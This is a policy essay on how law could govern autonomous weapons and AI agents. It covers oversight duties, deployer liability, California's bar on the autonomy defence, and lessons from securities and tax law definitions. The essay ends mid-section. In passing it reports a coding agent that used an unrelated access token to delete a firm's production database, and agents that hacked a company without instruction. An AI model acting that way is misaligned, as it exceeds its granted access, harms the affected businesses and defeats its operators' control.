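In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 argued that states should require "meaningful human control" over attacks, regardless of the weapon's design. Many supporters of this idea believe that a person should make decisions to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, so better technology would not resolve their concern. Focusing on human control also let states continue talks without agreeing on what autonomy is. In 2019 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles without an agreed definition. One of them is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

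But "meaningful" is at least as hard to define as "autonomous". Suppose a commander sends out a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds within ten kilometres over the next hour. The commander chose the kind of target, the area and the time, but did not see the radar that the drone hit. Governments would disagree about whether that is meaningful control. The experts' drafts of 2024 and 2025 used both approaches. They gave a broad working description of the weapons, then set requirements for human judgement and control suited to the context.

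Directive 3000.09, a US Defense Department policy from 2012, similarly combines a definition of autonomy with a requirement for human judgment. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, when deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. The weapon should finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for further input.

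The definition determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts some categories, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks that come too fast for a person to handle one by one.

The CCW states had a chance to start work on a treaty at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had drafted a mandate for fifteen days of treaty negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to move faster and finish a draft in 2027. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous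 weapons*, 2026).

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the proposal. On 21 November the states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "international instrument". They will decide only once it is drafted whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

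By then, disagreement over whether to have a binding treaty was a bigger obstacle than the lack of a definition. According to JURIST, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The American position shows that a government can require human judgement from its own forces and still oppose a treaty that would require it from everyone. Focusing on what people must do made it easier to say what a rule should achieve, but it did not persuade the most heavily armed countries to support one.

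### Whether oversight defeats the purpose of an agent

A law that makes people approve every step takes away much of the reason for buying an agent. Hacker and Holweg write that the autonomy of agents "stands in tension with" the oversight that Article 14 requires. They also doubt that a person can monitor an agent in real time, as Article 26 may seem to require, when it makes many decisions at high speed and in parallel. If the hiring firm's recruiter has to reread every application the agent has read, the agent saves the firm little work. The firm might then give up the agent, or it might keep it and have the recruiter approve its decisions faster, with less checking. Studies of human oversight give reasons to expect this kind of hasty approval.

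The usual reply is that a person's duties can cover the agent's authority and its limits without covering each step the agent takes. Hacker and Holweg propose that the law require an oversight schedule for agents in high-risk uses, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope for each review and a written record of the result. A recruiter on such a schedule might check the agent every morning and after every hundred decisions, and let it work without review in between.

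IMDA's framework includes a working example from Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and keeps a record. The director makes one decision a month and does not approve individual payments, yet it is clear who authorised the run and the worst the agent could do.

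Limits work well for payroll, where the worst outcome is mostly financial and a ceiling can contain it. They work less well for hiring. The recruiter can cap rejections at 950, but the harm comes from rejecting the wrong people, which the cap doesn't prevent. Limits work best when someone can describe a bad action in advance, and an agent can misjudge an unusual career while doing only what the recruiter authorised.

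Narrower authority would help. The recruiter could let the agent reject only applicants who lack a licence that the job legally requires, and have a person read the rest. If 600 of the 950 applicants lack the licence, reading the other 350 applications at three minutes each would take seventeen and a half hours. The firm would still save 30 hours, and a person would assess the applications that call for judgement. But a law that only required the firm to set limits would not ensure this result, because the firm could comply by authorising the agent to "reject unsuitable applicants".

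## The case for doing neither and holding deployers responsible

Some lawyers would enact neither the autonomy law nor the review law. They think a firm should be responsible for what it does and for the harm that results, whatever the system's level of autonomy and whether or not a person reviewed its decisions. Suppose the hiring agent rejects applicants over 50 more often than equally qualified younger ones. The firm may have broken age discrimination law, whether the agent ran at level 3 or level 5, and even if an employee clicked "approve all" on its decisions.

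A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, shows how broadly courts can apply old laws. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, got none of them, and sued the company for race, age and disability discrimination under statutes from 1964, 1967 and 1990. Although Workday was not the employer, a federal judge in California let much of the case proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had given its software some of the work of rejecting applicants. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

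There is also an economic argument, which is that a firm knows more than a lawmaker about the precautions its own systems need. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a formula. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Reading the 950 rejected applications takes 47.5 hours, which costs £1,425 at £30 an hour. If reading them would remove a 1 percent chance of a £500,000 discrimination award, the expected saving is £5,000 and the firm should pay the recruiter to read. A firm whose agent only books meeting rooms has no such award to fear and can skip the reading, without any lawmaker having to write an exemption for it.

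### What British regulators expect under existing law

Four British regulators have said publicly that current law covers agents: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Three weeks earlier, an ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Neely's *AI agents* (2026).

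The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need the regulator's authorisation. A company that calls itself a technology provider still needs authorisation if its agent carries on one of them. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. The line can't be quite that simple, since financial advice is on the list and an adviser need not move any money.

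A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the agent or bought it. The FCA also expects firms to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need, including under stress. As under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the system's autonomy affects how much a firm must do, not whether the rules apply.

Existing law, as regulators interpret it, also requires some human functions. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the CMA, in its guidance on consumer law, expects traders to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including how the agents handle refunds and complaints. Unlike the review law, consumer law makes treating customers fairly the trader's basic obligation, so a trader that holds the reviews but goes on misleading people has still broken the law.

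The regulators do not claim that existing law settles everything. In April 2026 the same forum said that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Firms had asked the forum for rules tied to different levels of autonomy, an approach that people in this camp want to avoid. The ICO is collecting evidence for a statutory code on agents.

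### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a single argument in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The legislature added the section through *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which the governor approved in October 2025.

If the nurse whose CV lost its second page on the way to the hiring agent sued in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent rejected her on its own. But the section preserves every other defence, and expressly mentions evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The firm could argue that it would have rejected her even with the second page, that nobody could have foreseen the fault, or that the toolmaker should bear some or all of the blame. She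 would also still have to show that the firm owed her a duty and broke it, because the section rules out one defence but does not itself make anybody liable.

Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, because a court might have rejected the excuse anyway. In the Air Canada case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the Canadian tribunal rejected the idea without any such statute. The prohibition also still allows a defendant to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is often what people mean when they say that an agent acted autonomously.

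The section does need a definition of AI, and it borrows a broad one, a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Hardly anyone will bother to evade it, because a firm that persuaded a court that its ranking tool was only a spreadsheet would gain only the right to argue that the spreadsheet caused the harm, which is a weak defence.

### Refining tort law

Tort law is the part of civil law that compensates people for harm other than breach of contract. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that it should be refined for AI agents, not overhauled. The main problem to address is what scholars call the responsibility gap. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that an AI system can cause harm, but the law treats it as an object, which cannot be responsible for anything.

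If a recruiter carelessly harms somebody in the course of the job, the employer is usually liable, even if it hired and trained the recruiter well. This is called vicarious liability. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the victim may have to prove that the firm itself was careless or that the product was defective. A firm could then reduce its liability by replacing a person with software, which is hard to defend.

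One refinement is to hold the firm responsible for its agent much as it is for a human recruiter. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the law on human agents a useful guide to when liability should arise, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Kolt also considers how well an agent should have to perform. By analogy with human specialists, a purpose-built hiring agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general office agent doing the same work. That seems fair to applicants, but Kolt notes that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that would make less reliable ones.

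Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, could also help. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a design defect as a feature that creates more risk than benefit. An "approve all" button beside 950 names, with no way to open the files, might qualify.

Banks have a financial reason to favour this approach, since they would bear the cost of new rules. UK Finance (2025), a banking trade body, warns against introducing additional regulation prematurely and wants supervisors to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Herbosch reaches a similar position without that financial interest.

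### Late remedies, missing proof and many hands

Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. Compensation may be adequate for a lost deposit, but it is a poor substitute for a career and no use after a catastrophe. Defenders reply that the prospect of paying compensation changes behaviour beforehand, and that regulators can enforce existing law before anyone is harmed. Meta told the CMA about its personal agent Muse some weeks before the planned British launch. The CMA (2026) reports that Meta then made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers, and the launch went ahead on 24 November.

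Meta came forward, but other firms may not. In a letter to ministers that month, the four regulators complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The prospect of paying damages also does little to deter a firm that can't pay them. A start-up with £100,000 in the bank has the same amount to lose whether its agent does £1 million of damage or £100 million.

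Insurance is the usual answer, because insurers have a reason to check a firm's precautions before anything goes wrong. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites an AI liability policy that the insurer HSB introduced for small businesses in March 2026. But the start-ups with the least to lose are the least likely to buy insurance. Lawmakers could make it compulsory, as most countries do for cars, but they would then have to define which agents need it.

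Proof is a bigger problem in the hiring case. Each of the 950 applicants sees one polite email and can't see the pattern across the others, so few will suspect they have a claim. If only one in five people with a good claim brings it, the firm's expected saving from reading the applications falls from £5,000 to £1,000. That is less than the £1,425 it would pay the recruiter, so the firm saves money by not reading them. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by five, but it would need some idea of how many claims never reach it.

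An applicant who proves the mistake must also prove what she lost because of it. If 50 people get interviews for one job, an applicant who wrongly missed out lost, on average, a 2 percent chance of being hired. A court that asks whether she would probably have got the job will find that she would not. English judges have sometimes awarded damages for a lost chance. In 1911 they upheld £100 for an actress who missed the final interview of a beauty contest with 50 finalists and twelve prizes. But she had a contract with the organiser, and job applicants rarely have such a contract.

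Lawmakers can ease the burden of proof. In 2022 the European Commission proposed that courts presume causation in some AI cases, but the plan failed. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* attributes the failure to disagreement among member states. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who missed out on a job.

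The number of companies involved can also make it hard to tell who is responsible. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model inside it, and a cloud provider hosted the data. A rental business that lost its bookings could blame any of them, or PocketOS. British regulators call this the "many hands" problem and, according to the law firm Ashurst, are concerned that it gets harder to identify who is responsible as agents interact and errors cascade.

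The simplest reply is to make the deployer pay first and let it recover what it can from the others. The victim then has one obvious company to pursue. Regulators already do something similar. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that a deployer's contract with its supplier does not remove the deployer's own liability to the regulator. But the developer may be the only one able to fix the model, and a small deployer is unlikely to recover much from a large developer whose standard terms limit what it owes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Interface's scheme would shift liability towards developers as autonomy rises, but that would bring back the need to measure autonomy.

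The liability approach is therefore strongest when the victim knows about the harm, can put a figure on it and has a defendant who can pay. A bank customer whose agent sends £5,000 to the wrong account is in that position. Most of the rejected applicants would need a regulator or a group action to take up their case.

### Three questions for the evidence

All three camps want someone to be held responsible for what agents do. They disagree about how firms, reviewers and courts will behave, and evidence can help answer three of the questions that divide them.

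| Question | Supporters of definitions expect | Supporters of human functions expect | Supporters of liability expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which kind of rule is easier to evade?** | Firms will struggle to avoid a measurable threshold if courts and regulators can look past labels | Firms will redesign or rename products to escape any definition, but gain little by escaping a duty that careful firms already meet | Firms will find ways around both, but cannot rename the harm |
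| **Do people perform the required functions?** | Reviewers will approve what they have not read, so testing the system protects more people | Reviewers will do the job if they have the time, information and authority | Reviewers will do the job when their employer pays for mistakes |
| **Which rules last?** | Thresholds will date, but regulators can update them | Duties will last because they refer to people and decisions | General duties of care will last longest, as they have through earlier technologies |

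The answers may not all favour the same camp. A duty to review could be very hard to evade and still protect nobody if reviewers approve everything without reading it. A compute threshold could work well for three years and then miss the models that matter. Liability might outlast both and still leave the 950 applicants without a remedy if they are unable to use the law in practice.

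## How securities law handled schemes built to fall outside its definitions

American securities law has relied on a broad definition of "security" since 1933, and promoters have spent much of that time designing investments to fall outside it. A security is an investment such as a share or a bond. Under the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who offers securities to the public must first register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, unless an exemption applies. Registration means disclosing audited accounts, the risks to buyers and the planned use of their money. This is expensive, and the disclosures may put buyers off. A seller who fails to register may have to refund buyers. A promoter who can convince a court that the product is land, whisky or software avoids these obligations.

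Meeting the Act's definition of a security therefore triggers the duty to register. The definition lists familiar instruments such as stocks and bonds, along with some vaguer terms. The Act doesn't define one of these, "investment contract", and most arguments about unusual schemes are about what it means.

### Orange groves in Florida

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether rows of citrus trees sold to the public could be securities. The Howey Company planted about 500 acres of groves a year in Florida and offered half to the public "to help us finance additional development". Most buyers lived outside Florida, and many had stayed at the company's hotel next to the groves. An acre was a row of 48 trees. Thirty-one of the buyers took less than five acres each, and their unfenced holdings averaged 1.33 acres, or about 64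 trees.

Howey also offered each buyer a service contract with a sister company, usually for ten years and with no option to cancel. The sister company took full possession of the land, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profits. Owners could not go onto their own plots to market the crop without the company's consent. Some visited once a year and made suggestions, but had no legal right to insist on them. On paper, Howey sold land and its sister company sold farming services. Neither company had registered anything with the SEC.

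Two lower courts accepted that description. The Supreme Court read the contracts together and found an investment contract, which it defined as a scheme with four parts:

1. people put in money
2. the money goes into a shared venture, or "common enterprise"
3. they expect to make a profit
4. the profit is to come solely from the efforts of others.

State courts had for years read "investment contract" broadly, looking at a deal's economic reality rather than its form, and the Court reasoned that Congress had adopted the phrase with that meaning. The Act was meant to ensure full and fair disclosure, which sellers could easily avoid if their own paperwork decided whether the Act applied. The justices also considered what the buyers wanted. A buyer in another state would have little use for 64 trees, which are seldom worth farming except as part of a larger grove. The Court wanted a principle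 "capable of adaptation to meet the countless and variable schemes" that promoters would devise. It also refused to excuse a seller for an honest mistake about the law, so the seller bears the risk of misreading a vague definition.

Justice Frankfurter dissented. Nine of the 51 buyers had not hired the service company, and he thought the lower courts had reasonable grounds for treating the two contracts as separate. He objected to bringing every innocent transaction under the Act because others might use similar ones to evade it. The majority replied that the Act covers offers as well as sales, so it was enough that Howey had offered both contracts.

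The word "solely" left a gap, because a promoter could give each investor some small task and argue that the profits came partly from the investor's own work. A federal appeals court closed it in 1973, in a case about self-improvement courses called Dare to Be Great, whose buyers earned commissions by bringing prospects to sales meetings. To prevent such evasion, the court asked whether the efforts of other people were "the undeniably significant ones" on which the enterprise depended. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, still uses this version. Courts have found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky.

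### Housing shares and a farmers' cooperative

Courts that look past a product's label can also find that the law doesn't cover it. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), residents of Co-op City, a vast housing cooperative in New York, sued under the securities laws after their monthly charges rose. To get a four-room flat, a resident had to buy $1,800 of "stock" and offer it back at the same price on leaving. The Supreme Court held that the stock was not a security, despite its name, because people had bought it to get somewhere to live. The SEC and CFTC note that the cooperative's bulletin stressed that the project was nonprofit.

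In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the Supreme Court held that notes a farmers' cooperative had sold to the public were securities. The notes were promises to repay with interest, and the cooperative went bankrupt owing $10 million to more than 1,600 people. The Court presumes that any note is a security unless factors such as the buyer's motive and the way the seller marketed it show otherwise. The Justice Department's brief in a later case, *SEC v. Edwards*, quotes *Reves* on the purpose of the securities laws, which is to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called". Tax judges have developed a similar anti-avoidance doctrine.

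### Crypto tokens and the claim that nobody is in charge

A crypto token is a digital unit that people hold and trade on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. From about 2016, companies raised large sums by selling tokens, often before the software that would use them existed. To stay outside the securities laws, many argued that their tokens did not meet the fourth part of the Howey test. Some presented their tokens as products to use, and some said their networks were decentralised, meaning that no company or group controlled them, so there were no "others" whose efforts could produce the profits.

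The DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain software, was an early example. In 2016 it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for cryptocurrency worth roughly $150 million. Token holders were supposed to run the fund by voting on which projects to finance, but Slock.it, the German company behind the project, chose the "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote. In a 2017 report, the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. It found that the holders' votes were largely "perfunctory" because the curators had already screened the options, and thousands of scattered, mostly anonymous holders could not organise to exert control. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned other issuers that a right to vote might not count as control.

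A year later a senior SEC official suggested in a speech that a token might no longer fall under the securities laws once its network was "sufficiently decentralized". This gave issuers a target, although nobody had said how much decentralisation was sufficient.

The SEC sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in December 2020. In July 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple's direct sales of roughly $730 million to institutions were investment contracts, but its sales of roughly $760 million on public exchanges were not. The judge reasoned that buyers on exchanges could not tell whether their money was going to Ripple or to another seller, so they had no reason to expect Ripple to use it to raise the price. Oddly, this gave professional investors the protection of the securities laws but denied it to members of the public. Less than three weeks later, another judge in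 the same court refused to distinguish between direct and exchange sales in a case about a different token. No appeals court resolved the disagreement, because both sides in the Ripple case dropped their appeals in August 2025, leaving Ripple with a $125 million penalty.

### US law in late 2026

The SEC published its interpretation in March 2026, and the CFTC said it would administer its own law consistently with it. The interpretation sorts crypto assets into five categories and names 16 tokens, including XRP, as "digital commodities" that are not securities in themselves. A token can still be subject to an investment contract if its issuer sells it by promising managerial work that buyers could reasonably expect to profit from. The contract ends once the issuer completes or publicly abandons that work, although the issuer may still be liable for misleading buyers. Courts can disagree with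 the interpretation because the Howey test remains binding. *SEC begins to clarify application of federal securities laws to crypto* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk, identifies the main uncertainty as when a token is subject to such a contract and for how long.

Some of the new detail could help issuers avoid the law. According to the SEC and CFTC, a promise with no milestones, funding or other sign of a workable plan probably does not create a reasonable expectation of profit. This gives issuers a reason to keep their plans vague, which is contrary to the purpose of a disclosure law. The agencies will also use an issuer's own description of decentralisation to judge whether it has kept a promise to decentralise its network.

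In August the SEC proposed further rules that would exempt token offerings of up to $5 million over four years or $75 million in any 12 months, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). An issuer could also certify that its investment contract had ended. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) notes that the SEC could still challenge the certification. The public had until 20 October to comment.

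Congress has not settled the matter either. The House passed the Clarity Act in July 2025. Amendment's summary of the bill, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, describes a process for certifying a blockchain as "mature", which would move its token from the SEC's supervision to the CFTC's. In September 2026 a Senate vote to advance the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill expires on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it, according to Daodu's *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026).

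### What the flexible definition achieved and what it cost

The Court wrote its test in a case about citrus groves, and 71 years later the SEC could apply it to a fund that existed as software. Congress did not have to foresee blockchains or chinchilla farming. If the 1933 definition had only listed the kinds of investment known at the time, it would have missed nearly all of these schemes, and promoters could have sold them legally until Congress amended it. This is good evidence for an autonomy definition, which depends on courts looking past an "approve all" button.

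But more than eight and a half years passed between the DAO report and the 2026 interpretation, and the Ripple case alone took more than four and a half. During that time an issuer could get careful legal advice and still not know whether its token was a security. The answer also came to depend on who ran the SEC. Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* describes a "materially changed regulatory posture" under the SEC's current chairman, even though the Howey test is the same one the agency used against Ripple.

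The SEC's approach was also a cause, along with the vague definition. The SEC made most of its crypto policy by suing companies, which critics called "regulation by enforcement", when it could have issued a full interpretation years earlier. That would have taken a lot of work, as the proposal of August 2026 ran to 401 pages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, the SEC is now giving the law its content in advance, after years of leaving that to the courts.

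The SEC could not have avoided all of the difficulty. The SEC and CFTC say the Howey test is hard to apply to crypto partly because people have "varying degrees of control" over these systems. A regulator that defined autonomy would face the same problem with every agent.

### Who the adviser is

Another securities law definition, that of "investment adviser", is already hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose a retired teacher asks a trading agent to grow $50,000 of savings, and it sells her index fund to buy risky options. One company developed the agent, a second runs the trading platform, and a third licenses the agent to customers. An investment adviser must legally act in a client's best interest, but it is not obvious which of the three, if any, was her adviser. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) raises this question about retail trading agents and says the SEC may answer it case by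 case, in disputes that could last years. Democrats on a House committee have asked the SEC for its view, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarises the last of five articles by Joe Hall, a partner at the firm. Hall argues that the problem lies in categories such as "adviser", which assume activities "performed by humans, in firms, under conditions of human supervision and control". He would ask which system produced the outcome and who put that system on the market, rather than who acted. He wants Congress to act promptly so that regulators do not repeat the trial and error of crypto. Expecting Congress to do so looks optimistic after the Senate's vote on the Clarity Act.

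The argument is stronger for some parts of securities law than for others. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser can be a company, and firms that give automated advice have registered under it for years. This works well when one company builds, runs and sells the service. In the teacher's case, three companies share those jobs. A rule that named the responsible company would identify which one she should pursue, which a definition of autonomy would not do. Regulators of automated trading have partly taken this approach by imposing staffing duties.

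Fraud is a harder case because it usually requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or something close to it. The duty to register does not require scienter, so an honest mistake was no defence for Howey. In another summary from the series, Davis Polk says liability depends on being able to attribute conduct to people and assess their intent. Hall returns to the problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, written after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. If an agent manipulated a share price without human instruction, prosecutors might find a victim, a loss and a responsible firm, but nobody who had intended the manipulation.

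### Applying the Howey test to autonomy

In a definition of autonomy, the closest match to "the efforts of others" is whose choices determine the result. In each of these cases, somebody appears to take part while somebody or something else does the important work.

| Who appears to take part | What they do | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Grove owner** | Visits once a year and makes suggestions | The service company's farming and marketing |
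| **DAO token holder** | Votes on proposals that the curators have approved | The work of Slock.it and the curators |
| **Recruiter** | Clicks "approve all" under 950 names | The hiring agent's ranking |

A lawmaker could redraft the autonomy law along these lines, so that a system counts as rejecting applicants without a person's approval whenever its choices are the significant ones, even if a person clicks to approve them. A court that followed *Howey* would give little weight to a single click on a list of 950 names. It would probably also treat never replying to those applicants as rejecting them, since the effect is the same.

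Crypto issuers and AI firms would have opposite incentives, however. The SEC and CFTC call a crypto system decentralised if it "functions and operates autonomously" with nobody in control. Autonomy helps to take a token outside the securities laws, so issuers exaggerate it. An autonomy law for AI agents would apply to systems that are autonomous, so firms would exaggerate how much their staff do. Regulators who have learned to find hidden control in crypto would have to learn to recognise when the human control an AI firm claims is missing.

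A more serious difference is that courts applying *Howey* often care more about what investors could do than about what they did. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that general partners normally cannot claim their stakes are securities, because they have the legal power to run the business even if they leave the work to a manager. The court made exceptions for partners who had almost no power in practice, knew too little to use it or could not realistically replace the manager. A skilled recruiter who has full authority to overrule a hiring agent but approves everything unread is like a partner who never comes to meetings. Denying the partner protection is reasonable, since the partner could have avoided the loss. But when the recruiter does not read the files, the applicants suffer. An autonomy law would therefore have to look at what the recruiter did, and securities cases are less useful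 for that.

Evidence would also be harder to get. A promoter has to advertise to the public, so the promises that create an investment contract are usually on record in a sales pitch or on a website. A firm sets up its hiring agent in private and can change how much the agent does alone from day to day. Investors know when they have lost money, and the chance of a refund gives them a reason to sue, but few of the 950 applicants would suspect that they had a claim.

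## How tax law handled transactions built to fit its definitions

Unlike promoters in the securities cases, who wanted to avoid a definition, taxpayers often want to meet one, because Congress taxes some kinds of transaction more lightly than others. A lawyer who knows the wording can design a transaction that has every feature the statute lists but accomplishes nothing else. Under an autonomy law, firms could similarly design systems to avoid the definition of an autonomous system or to meet the terms of an exemption for supervised ones.

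### A reorganisation that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But the Revenue Act of 1928 let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a "reorganization", which it defined to include a company's transfer of assets to another company controlled by the same shareholders.

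On 18 September Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its stock to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. After subtracting a cost of $57,325.45, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

Justice Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), accepted that Gregory had followed the statute's words and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. He put her motive aside. She lost because Congress had used "reorganisation" to mean the reorganisation of a business, and the company Averill had no business. It existed for six days to transfer shares from one owner to another, which Sutherland called "a mere device".

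Learned Hand had reached the same result in the Second Circuit's decision below, *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He reasoned that a transaction can match the dictionary meaning of every term in a definition and still not be what Congress meant. But he also conceded that "as the articulation of a statute increases, the room for interpretation must contract". This is a problem for anyone who wants an autonomy law to be both exact and hard to evade. A court can hold a taxpayer to the ordinary meaning of "reorganization", but "more than ten messages in a row without a person's approval" has much less meaning beyond its literal terms, so a firm whose agent stops after ten could fairly say it complied.

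Gregory's case was also an easy one. If she had given Averill a small business and kept it running for two years, the Court would have had a harder time calling the reorganization a disguise.

### Counting to four

The closest tax precedent for a scale of autonomy is a test that American officials used from 1960 to 1996 to decide which businesses to tax as corporations. A corporation pays tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on what it distributes. In a partnership, only the partners pay tax on the profit. At the 1988 rates of 34 percent for corporations and 28 percent for well-off individuals, $100 of distributed profit left shareholders with $47.52 and partners with $72.

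Some businesses are not formally corporations but work much like them. To sort these, the Treasury's regulations listed four characteristics:

- **continuity of life:** the business survives the death or departure of an owner
- **centralised management:** a group smaller than all the owners runs it
- **limited liability:** no owner is personally liable for its debts
- **free transferability:** an owner can sell their whole interest, including any say in management, without the others' consent.

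A business with three or four of these paid tax as a corporation. One with two or fewer was a partnership.

In 1954, a Montana doctor named Kintner persuaded a court that his group practice counted as a corporation, which gave him access to a tax break on pensions. *The Story of LLCs*, a history by Hamill, a former Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lawyer, explains that the IRS rewrote its rules in 1960 to restrict access to that tax break by making corporate status harder to get. Lawyers called the new rules the Kintner regulations. The change also made it easier for businesses that wanted to be partnerships to qualify as partnerships.

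In the 1970s investors in two California property ventures, one of them a block of student flats, claimed the ventures' losses on their own tax returns, which only partners could do. The Tax Court ruled against them in October 1975, withdrew its opinion 17 days later and then ruled for them. In the final opinion, *Larson v. Commissioner* (1976), Judge Tannenwald found that the ventures had two of the four corporate characteristics in the regulations, and he gave each characteristic equal weight. He suggested that the regulations' "apparently mechanical approach" was an attempt to bring some certainty to a difficult subject. A dissent objected to deciding the case by a "rigid numerical requirement" and ignoring other ways in which the ventures resembled corporations.

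Tannenwald also acknowledged that, on the court's reading, a limited partnership would probably never have continuity of life. Such a business therefore already lacked one of the four corporate characteristics, and needed to lack only one more to be taxed as a partnership.

### The company that scored two

In 1977 Wyoming created a new kind of business, the limited liability company (LLC), at the request of the oil exploration company Hamilton Brothers. Hamilton's advisers had drafted the statute so that an LLC would protect every owner from its debts and still fail two of the four tests. The IRS's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Is Classified as a Partnership* (1988) applies the tests to a property company with 25 members.

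| Characteristic | The Wyoming company | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised management** | Three of the 25 members run it | Yes |
| **Limited liability** | No member or manager is liable for its debts | Yes |
| **Continuity of life** | It dissolves when a member dies or leaves, unless all the others agree to continue | No |
| **Free transferability** | A buyer gets a share of the profits, but no part in management unless all the other members agree | No |

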